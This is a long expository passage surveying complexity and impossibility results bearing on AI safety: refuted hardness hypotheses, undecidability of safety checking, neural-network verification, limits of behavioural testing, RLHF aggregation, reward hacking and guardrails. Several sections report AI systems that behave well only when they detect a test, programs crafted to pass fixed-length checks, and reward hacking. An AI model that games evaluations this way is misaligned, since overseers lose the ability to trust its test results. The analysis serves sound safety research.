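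ETH was a poor guide to practical computing even before it was refuted. It concerned the worst case for very large n, and programs had already solved particular problems with thousands of variables, such as the colouring of Pythagorean triples. Neither the hypothesis nor its refutation determines how long it will take to compute a given timetable.

### What the old theorems still prove

The reductions from 3-SAT remain correct. Each proves that if some other problem has a fast algorithm, then 3-SAT has one too. As long as researchers believed that 3-SAT had no fast algorithm, this was a reason to think that the other problem had none either. Now that 3-SAT has a fast algorithm, the reduction is no longer evidence that the other problem lacks one.

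Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH, GeekWeek reports. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Reductions in the other direction, to problems like 3-SAT, can now produce faster algorithms. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) proved that an ordinary machine needs only 2<sup>O(t/√log t)</sup> steps to simulate t steps of a machine that may guess a certificate and then check it. This confirms a conjecture of Lipton's by a wide margin. Translating the whole computation into 3-SAT at once takes about t log t variables, and the extra factor of log t more than cancels the saving of √log t. Strassle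 and Subercaseaux therefore cut the computation into short segments and translated each separately.

Many of the old lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues in the MIT Hardness Group replace ETH with a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) states that, for every ε above 0, no algorithm solves all lists of conditions of total length L in O(2<sup>L<sup>1−ε</sup></sup>) steps, where each condition can be any length. Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to the same claim about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L.

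The new algorithms do not refute SH, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. For ε = 0.1 and n = 10<sup>100</sup>, an algorithm that violated SH would need an exponent of about n divided by ten billion, whereas the new algorithms' exponent would still be 0.36n even if their hidden constant were 1.

To transfer an old result, researchers again need to know how much the reduction enlarges the problem. If it turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into a problem of size N = s<sup>b</sup>, SH rules out every algorithm for the second problem with a running time of

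$$2^{O(N^{1/b-\varepsilon})}$$

for any ε above 0. Such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT with an exponent of about s<sup>1−bε</sup>, which SH forbids. The table compares the exponents that the two hypotheses exclude for four problems.

| Problem | Size after the reduction | Excluded under ETH | Excluded under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing points with no lines between them | N ≈ s | o(N) | N<sup>1−ε</sup> |
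| Round trip through every point of a flat network | N ≈ s² | o(√N) | N<sup>1/2−ε</sup> |
| Guarding a hilly terrain with few guards | N ≈ s³ | o(N<sup>1/3</sup>) | N<sup>1/3−ε</sup> |
| k × k Clique | k ≈ s/log s | o(k log k) | k<sup>1−ε</sup> |

The first three bounds lose very little, but the last also loses a logarithmic factor. In k × k Clique, a network's points are arranged in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that a line joins every pair of chosen points. There are k<sup>k</sup> choices, or 2<sup>k log₂ k</sup>. Under ETH, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k. SH does not rule out an exponent proportional to k, because such an algorithm would only give an exponent of about s/log s for 3-SAT. For k = 16, that could be the difference between 2<sup>64</sup> steps and 2<sup>16</sup>.

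Szeider suggests adopting the lost bound for k × k Clique as a hypothesis. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, instead uses the older assumption that no algorithm running in F(k) × n<sup>c</sup> steps, with the same power c for every k, can find k points among n that are all joined to each other. Molter uses it to restore some of the missing logarithmic factors, for example in a bound on colouring a network with as few colours as possible. The restored bounds exclude slightly fewer algorithms than the old ones, since they apply only when the size at which each saving begins can be computed.

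The edit distance theorem also still has some support. A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would give a fast one for k-SAT, but nobody knows how to turn a fast k-SAT algorithm into a fast one for Orthogonal Vectors. Chukhin points out that this leaves open the conjecture that no algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors is much faster than checking all pairs. The lower bound for edit distance needs only this conjecture, which is the kind of weaker assumption Indyk had wanted. Chukhin has also proved, without any unproved assumption, that constant-depth circuits can't do much better than checking all pairs when the number of conditions is large enough.

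The replacement hypotheses could fail too. Earlier in October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had refuted another standard assumption, that finding three numbers that add to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps. Their algorithm takes O(n<sup>1.9992</sup>) steps. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether the 3-SAT version of SH is reasonable. Some evidence supports it beyond the lack of a better algorithm, since Majdoddin proved that one family of algorithms similar to Anthropic's cannot refute it. But the proof does not rule out any other methods, and Brunner and colleagues have already listed weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails. Their list includes the case where P equals NP, for which they would study what power of the input length 3-SAT requires.

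## Can an AI system be proved safe?

The undecidability of the halting problem does not depend on an unproved hypothesis, unlike the lower bounds that were overturned in October 2026. Several researchers have used it to argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. If harmful actions count as outputs, "never does anything harmful" is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has this property. AI systems are programs, so the theorem seems to apply to them.

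### A checker for every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) made the argument precise by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether harm will result. The proof uses the same reduction as for programs that output 7, with a harmful action in place of the output. A program that runs another program T in isolation and then harms humans does harm exactly when T halts, so a checker for harm would solve the halting problem. The proof assumes that running T in isolation is harmless and that the programming language has at least one command that harms people.

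This result concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine, that is, block its actions when they would do harm and allow them otherwise.

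Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must judge programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper can read each program and spend unlimited time on it, but needs a certificate for every verdict. Pérez-Acle assumes that the programming language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. If the rule forbids a certain action, every violation has a certificate, which is the number of steps after which the action occurs. But no system of certificates can cover all the safe programs without also covering some unsafe ones.

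If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, no system of certificates can cover all the programs that obey it, or all the programs that break it. For any machine, one can write a program that responds to request number n by simulating the machine for n steps. If the machine halts within those steps, the program loops forever; otherwise it answers 0. This program obeys the rule exactly when the machine never halts. A second program simulates the machine until it halts and only then answers requests, so it breaks the rule exactly when the machine never halts. A system that covered all programs of either kind could therefore be used to certify every machine that never halts, which no system of certificates can do.

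Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given set of rules cannot certify. The program, which is only slightly longer than the checker, searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rules never certify an unsafe program, they cannot certify this one, so its search never succeeds and it is safe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. A computable rule turns each program into its successor, and the result depends only on what the program computes. The theorem assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, as is its successor, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether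 the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe, rather than one of each.

The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can determine whether a system's next version will be safe, even when we know the current one is. That conclusion would mean that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes could have a lasting guarantee. In an example from the same paper, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule that produces the next version deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is never safe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the next one will not be. The only hard part is finding out whether the current program is safe. The theorem also does not apply to rules that never make a safe program unsafe, which are the ones a careful designer would want.

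### From all programs to one system

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected to Alfonseca's argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know whether a particular program is safe. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

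The objection is correct. Whether one particular system is safe is a single question, so it cannot be undecidable, but a proof may still be hard to find. One of Pérez-Acle's programs performs the forbidden action if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so proving it safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture. Proving a particular AI system safe might be equally difficult, but Rice's theorem does not show that it is.

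Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run every program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That reply is less reassuring now that AI agents routinely write and run code. But even a machine that can run any program is limited in what it can do. If a computer has no network connection, no program on it can send an email, and we can prove this without examining the programs. Alfonseca's proof therefore depends as much on the machine having a harmful command as on its ability to run every program. A machine that has such a command and runs any program it is given is clearly unsafe on some inputs, and we can know this without an algorithm.

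*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. The same distinction weakens this argument, because a system that can run unpredictable programs may still behave predictably in the respects that matter.

The theorems are more relevant to Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, who cannot know in advance which programs an AI agent will write. But a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden one is enough, even without a correct verdict on every program. Operating systems already use this approach for small extension programs in a format called eBPF. A verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some that are safe.

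Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to find out how often short tests go wrong. About 1.6 per cent of the programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, leaving aside programs whose status remained unknown. But someone trying to deceive the gatekeeper can make a program behave safely until any test of fixed length is over. Short tests may therefore be good enough to catch ordinary mistakes but useless against an AI system trying to get a harmful program admitted.

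### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

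Trained neural networks can meet the second requirement. A network without loops performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and could go on forever, but operators stop it after a set number of tokens. Agents could also run forever, because they call a model repeatedly until a task is finished. Melo and colleagues suggest using a counter to limit an agent's total number of steps.

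Requiring a program to always stop is not enough to make its safety decidable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. For example, a program could take a number n, simulate another program for n steps, and output 7 if that program has halted by then and 0 otherwise. It would always stop, but a general method for deciding whether such programs ever output 7 would solve the halting problem. The inputs must be limited too. If they have L bits, there are 2<sup>L</sup> of them, and a computer could in principle check each one.

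Building from proven components works less well for trained networks, though it does work for some properties. For example, if a network's last step always produces a number between 0 and 1, the output is in the right range for a probability whatever the network has learned. But a network's components are additions, multiplications and other simple operations, none of which is safe or unsafe by itself. Whether a language model gives dangerous advice depends on the combined effect of billions of trained numbers.

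For such properties, Melo and colleagues propose a filter in which a judge function checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee depends only on the judge, so it holds for any network that halts, even an untrained one. The hard part is then writing the judge, which Melo and colleagues assume already exists. The filters that companies use today are themselves trained networks, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that these come without proofs. A judge that checks one output at a time could also miss harm that an agent causes through a series of individually harmless steps.

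Gumbau Mezquita objects that undecidability also applies to finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in every possible finite system. However, someone who installs one model on known hardware needs an answer only for that system, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search could provide it. The obstacle for a fixed finite system is the amount of computation the search would require.

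### What it costs to check a network

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000<sup>1000</sup> = 10<sup>5000</sup> different inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them.

Pérez-Acle considers a checker that reads a program's text and must determine whether the program will perform the forbidden action within T steps. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, as long as the checker answers early enough to leave time within the T steps. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on some programs, which is hardly faster than running them.

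The difficulty appears even in simple neural networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If we knew which units output 0, the rest of the calculation would be linear and easy to analyse. But n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns of zero and nonzero outputs. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*.

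A reduction from 3-SAT shows why. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "a, b or c is true" becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c)$$

which is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a condition requires b to be false, 1 − b takes the place of b. The inputs of a network can also lie between 0 and 1, so for each variable a we subtract the penalty a − ReLU(2a − 1). This is 0 if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. For m conditions, the total can reach m only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast way to determine which outputs a network can produce would therefore solve 3-SAT.

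An input that makes the network misbehave is a short proof that it is unsafe, but a proof that no such input exists may be enormous, like the proof about Pythagorean triples. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that checking safety is coNP-complete and uses this to support the view that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". That conclusion is too strong, because a coNP-complete problem is decidable and many cases of it may be easy. A network may also be safe even if checking it takes too long.

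Verifying a network can become harder when it runs repeatedly and takes its last output as its next input, as happens when it steers a machine. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks with at most four units in each layer and asked whether such a network can get from a given set of starting points to a given set of end points. The problem is NP-complete for a single run and undecidable when the number of runs is unlimited, because the network can then imitate any computer program.

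With a limit on the number of runs, the problem is decidable, which supports Melo's demand for a step counter. But a ten-digit limit allows billions of runs, and Bournez and colleagues proved that when the limit is part of the problem and written in binary, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. The undecidability proof also assumes unlimited precision, because it stores a program's whole memory in the digits of a few numbers, whereas real chips round numbers after a fixed number of digits.

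Language models use networks called transformers, in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified kind in which each position draws on only one other, the best match. It considers the problem of deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, where "accepting" could stand for producing a forbidden output. This problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed to solve it grows exponentially with the size of the transformer.

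A small transformer can recognize the record of a very long count, because it only has to compare each entry with earlier ones to check that the count continues correctly. Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed transformers whose size grows only as a fixed power of n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10<sup>308</sup>, so no test on texts of ordinary length would reveal that the transformer accepts anything. Actual language models, however, limit input length. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, any accepted text is a short certificate that the model accepts something, so deciding whether such a text exists is again in NP.

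### What verification tools can prove

Programs such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN can prove some properties of trained networks despite these worst-case results. A typical task is to take a photo that a network has labelled correctly and prove that the label stays the same however the pixels change, as long as each pixel changes by only a small amount.

Like the program analyser Astrée, many of these tools calculate with ranges, and they divide the problem into cases when the ranges are too wide. Suppose a network calculates ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges shows only that the result is at most 2. If we treat positive and negative x separately, one of the terms is always 0, so the result is at most 1 in both cases. Each further unit we divide on can double the number of cases,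 which is why the running time can grow exponentially.

According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, these tools, which developers compare in a yearly competition, have made substantial progress on networks without loops or attention, but transformers remain "largely out of reach". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also describes work on verifying transformers as sparse so far. Engineers can therefore prove useful properties of some smaller networks but have no comparable way to prove that a large language model will never explain how to make a certain poison.

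The proofs about photos are also narrow. If a network recognizes a stop sign in one photo, a tool may be able to prove that slight changes to the pixels will not make the network misread the sign. The proof does not cover a photo of the same sign from another angle, because the pixels differ too much.

### What passing tests can show

Developers of large models therefore rely mostly on tests, but no finite number of tests can rule out different behaviour on untested inputs. For example, a program could store the right answers to a million test questions and do something else whenever it receives a question outside that set.

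Random sampling gives a weaker but useful guarantee. If 3,000 randomly sampled tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, provided that the tests resemble actual use and the system behaves the same way in both.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a theorem about systems whose behaviour can depend on signs that they are being tested. If evaluators see only a finite amount of such a system's behaviour, good test results cannot show whether it always follows the rules or follows them only during tests, because both kinds of system could produce those results. As an example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of a test. The model behaved differently when the prompt had the same meaning but lacked those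 signs.

Such tests have no chance of detecting the problem, which corresponds to d = 0 in the search for newts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system misbehaves in use then stays unchanged, however many tests it passes. Passing them can still lower the probability of other kinds of fault.

The two kinds of system produce the same results only if the dishonest one recognizes every test in which it would otherwise misbehave. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, only about 300 of the 3,000 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Evaluators can therefore improve a test by making it harder to distinguish from real use, for example by taking questions from past conversations. But they need to know how often the system recognizes a test, which they may not be able to measure reliably.

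There is some evidence that the problem affects real evaluations. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts that describe how safety tests work. The models then refused harmful requests more often in those tests. A higher score after such training may not mean that a model is safer in use, though the result does not show that the models intended to deceive anyone.

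Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need information beyond a system's inputs and outputs. Developers have this information in principle, because they have the complete program and all the numbers learned in training. A proof based on these would cover behaviour that no test has triggered, but finding one again raises the problem of how much computation it takes to check a network.

### Which property the proof covers

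Even a complete proof covers only the property that someone has written down. Pérez-Acle's definition of confidentiality, for instance, requires a program to publish the same values whichever of two secrets it knows. A program that publishes the same report either way, but waits an hour first if the secret is 1, meets this definition, yet anyone who times the program can learn the secret. The definition could include timing, but someone would still have to think of power consumption and anything else an observer might measure.

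Harm is much harder to define than a leak. Alfonseca's proof assumes a command that harms humans, and Melo's filter assumes a correct judge. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden action is a specified event, not a model of harm. An action such as sending an email is easy to specify, but its consequences depend on who reads the email and what they do next.

Großmann argues that some of the relevant facts may not exist yet when someone writes the definition. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows at the time, the work is harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same knowledge could help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. A proof that the system never helps with anything on a list of dangerous projects would still be correct, but the list would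 be out of date.

Großmann concludes from this and similar problems that nobody can solve AI safety once and for all by verifying a property of a model. He accepts that narrow goals, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, may be achievable under limited conditions. Engineers can sometimes prove that such restrictions hold without analysing the network. For example, if an agent can spend money only through a small program that caps payments at $100 a day, a proof that the program works is enough to establish the limit, but not to show that the agent will spend the money on what its owner wants.

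## Impossibility results about specifying and controlling AI behaviour

Defining how an AI system should behave is hard partly because the properties people want can conflict. Companies that make chatbots, for example, want answers that help honest users without helping dishonest ones. Several theorems prove conflicts between desired properties, much as Arrow's theorem did for voting rules.

### Advice that an attacker can also read

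*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests to the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5. The chatbot refused to suggest ways to make a co-worker unhappy. But when the user claimed to expect such treatment from a co-worker, it listed the likely tactics, which would be just as useful to a bully. Mattsson and colleagues studied games in which a defender and an attacker can both read an AI's advice, to find out whether a cleverer answer could help only the honest user.

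In the simplest game, a treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and two players, an attacker and a defender, each pick a place to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they split it. Without advice, each player gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the attacker still guesses right half the time, so the defender gets half the treasure in those cases and all of it in the others, or 3/4 on average. If the AI tells both players, they both go to the right place and each gets half, so public advice leaves the defender no better off than no advice.

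The main theorem is about advice that saves computation. Suppose a guard can protect either a bank or a shop, and a thief chooses which to rob. If robbed while unguarded, the bank loses 3 units and the shop loses 1. The guard does best by protecting the bank three quarters of the time, because the average loss is then 3/4 of a unit wherever the thief goes. The thief does best by making the guard's two options equally bad. If he robs the bank with probability q, the average loss is 3q when the guard protects the shop and 1 − q when the guard protects the bank. These are equal when q is 1/4.

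In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding out which ones are worth using. The defender's best strategy reveals this for both sides (apart from rare games with certain ties), and the attacker can then find his own best strategy by solving linear equations. If he can solve such equations and can compute everything the defender can, no AI can meet all of these conditions:

- In every game, the AI gives the defender enough information to compute her best strategy.
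- In at least one game, the attacker cannot compute his.
- The advice and everything needed to interpret it are public.

The theorem matters only if the attacker needs the advice. Ordinary computers can solve games of this type in polynomial time, so the theorem has to assume that the players have less computing power than that. It also relies on an unproved hypothesis that such players cannot solve every game. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a version for a harder game, in which the defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether an exactly even split exists, which is an NP-complete problem, and the defender's best strategy reveals the answer.

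The theorem also defines harm broadly. A guard who protects the bank three quarters of the time loses 3/4 of a unit on average, even if the thief knows his best strategy. In every game of this type, the defender's best strategy guarantees her a minimum result whatever the attacker knows. Public advice can remove the benefit of facing a clumsy attacker, and it endangers defenders who do not follow it, but it cannot lower that minimum.

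The assumption that advice must be public is the easiest to change. Companies already release some of their most advanced models only to approved users at first. A chatbot could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would, although an attacker may be willing to invent a story. Another way around the result is to publish only part of what the AI knows. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations, two in which only the defender's choice matters and two in which only the attacker's does. If the AI reveals everything, each player gets 1/2 on average. If it reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters, the defender gets 3/4 on average.

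Private advice can even leave the player who receives it worse off when the players' interests are not completely opposed. In one example, the defender gets 3 units without an AI. Once the attacker knows that an AI will privately inform her, he changes his choice, and she gets only 2.

### Learning from people who disagree

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and training then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. When people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, so *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The theorem assumes that only rankings are available, but developers could ask people for more than rankings. Other results concern the methods developers actually use.

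Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that if the reward model can give each response any score, the standard method ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This amounts to counting points in an election. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 individual comparisons and blue wins 6, so the reward model gives red the highest score. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority vote. Blue then wins, because a majority prefers it to each of the other colours. Neither outcome is obviously wrong, since blue is the majority's favourite but the last choice of two people, while red is nobody's last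 choice.

It is harder to defend a reward model that contradicts a preference everyone shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can happen when the model calculates each score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Training chooses the weights that minimize a total penalty. For each person who prefers response a to response b, the usual penalty is

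$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}\right)$$

where r is the score. The penalty is small if a scores much higher than b, and large if it scores much lower.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows what goes wrong in an example with one person and two features, friendliness and accuracy. The size of the weights is limited by requiring their squares to add up to 1, and the person considers accuracy five times as important as friendliness.

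| Response | Friendliness | Accuracy | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | about −0.01 |

The person prefers A to C and C to B. Response A is much friendlier than the other two, so the comparisons with A influence the weights most, and the model puts almost all its weight on friendliness. It then ranks B above C, although the only person it learned from prefers C. When the model learns from several people who disagree about a pair, the weights stay small without an imposed limit, because a large difference in score brings a large penalty from one side or the other.

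Ge and colleagues proved that the problem affects a wide class of penalties, including the usual one. Methods that minimize these penalties can also fail to produce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when the model could represent it. Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that achieves both goals with the same kind of reward model, so the two goals are compatible. The rule chooses a ranking directly instead of minimizing a penalty.

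The proof assumes a very simple reward model, but Hollender and Kraiczy found that unanimity can still fail when the scores are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Changing the data looks more promising. They proved that, under some further assumptions, even the simple model respects unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the responses in every pair are equally far apart. Real data are not like this, but developers can influence which pairs people compare. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes how the reward model's weights are chosen, to keep violations of both conditions small, and reports better results than the standard method on real preference data.

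None of these theorems shows how often violations happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues concede that a large group will rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A model that violates unanimity could score a response above one that is both more helpful and more honest.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If each person compares two responses once, an indifferent population can produce the same data as a bitterly divided one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under mild assumptions about people's preferences.

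### Principles that conflict with each other

A single person's principles can also conflict. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) considers AI systems whose decisions affect how many people will live and how well, for example by allocating medical resources. Such a system might use an objective function to rank all possible outcomes from worst to best. Philosophers have proved that no such ranking satisfies every one of a set of principles that most people find hard to reject.

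In the simplest of these theorems, one principle is that some population with very good lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose that 1,000 people with a welfare of 100 are such a population. The other principles then allow three changes:

1. Raise these people's welfare to 101 and add a million people with a welfare of 1. This does not make things worse, because the first group gains and the new people have lives worth living.
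2. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. This is at least as good because it removes the inequality, provided that enough people were added in the first step.
3. Raise everyone's welfare to 3, which is clearly better.

The result is better than the original population, yet everyone in it has a life barely worth living. This contradicts the first principle.

Eckersley concluded that AI systems should not use a single fixed ranking for high-stakes decisions. A system could instead assign probabilities to different rankings, and ask for human supervision when no option is clearly the most likely to be best. However, every ranking violates at least one of the four judgements in the argument, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. With n judgements in the cycle, at least one must be 1/n or more.

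When the theorem is applied to AI, its most questionable assumption is that the system must rank every possible population. A program that chooses among a few treatments may never face all four comparisons. Eckersley replied that even small decisions can involve the same conflicts. That is plausible for a hospital budget but less so for most software. Uncertainty does not remove the conflict either, because the system or its supervisor still has to act.

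### Rewards that stand in for the goal

Developers often give an AI system a proxy reward, which is easier to measure than what they really want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when pursuing a proxy can make the true result worse. They call the proxy and the true reward hackable if one policy (way of behaving) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

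Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 unit to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or does not.

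But suppose the robot may also make random choices. If it always cleans only the attic, it scores 1 on the proxy and its work is worth 1 unit. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, it scores 0.9 on the proxy and its work is worth 1.9 units, on average. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worth less, so the same two rewards are now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If a system can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy. But if only finitely many policies are available, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*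 (2026) found in the original theorem. Knowing that such a proxy exists does not help developers find it when they cannot write down the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to systems that plan with an imperfect model of their surroundings. Such a system may choose a plan that works in the model but fails in reality. Restricting the system to finitely many policies does not guarantee a useful model that avoids this problem. But if small losses are acceptable, the system can safely plan a limited number of steps ahead.

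The weakest part of the original result is its definition of hackable. It counts every pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackable rewards do not guarantee hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not show whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial or harmful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore goes further than the theorem when it describes a tendency to exploit flawed proxies as inevitable, even though that claim is about unconstrained optimization against a fixed judge.

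Skalse and colleagues nevertheless cite experiments in which optimizing a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what people worry about, in which hacking occurs only if training on the proxy gives a worse true result than an existing base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking in some cases.

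### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Companies also use guardrails, which are rules and filters that block forbidden requests. Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST argues that every finite set of guardrails will fail to block some forbidden prompts. The argument, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem.

The proof concerns the length of programs that print a given prompt. For any number n, only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so they can print only finitely many prompts. Vassilev argues that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so some of them need a longer program. Suppose a checker could prove, for some forbidden prompt, that every program printing it is longer than n bits. Then a program could search through all proofs until it found one like this, and print the prompt. This program needs only a fixed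 part and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the proof, so the checker can never find such a proof.

This shows that the checker cannot prove certain facts about program length, but a guardrail does not need those facts to determine whether a prompt is forbidden. A filter that blocks every prompt never lets a forbidden one through, and neither does one that accepts only prompts from an approved list. Vassilev's argument applies to these filters too, so it cannot show that every filter can be evaded.

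Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same problem. There are only finitely many such prompts, so a complete list of forbidden ones exists in principle. He correctly points out that nobody could test them all, but this is a limit on resources and does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

Vassilev's argument from the ambiguity of language is better. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and no filter can always tell which from the words alone. Other researchers have proved limits on filtering itself, including a result, cited by Großmann, that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Vassilev's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the rules is sensible even without his theorem.

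### Is advanced AI uncontrollable?

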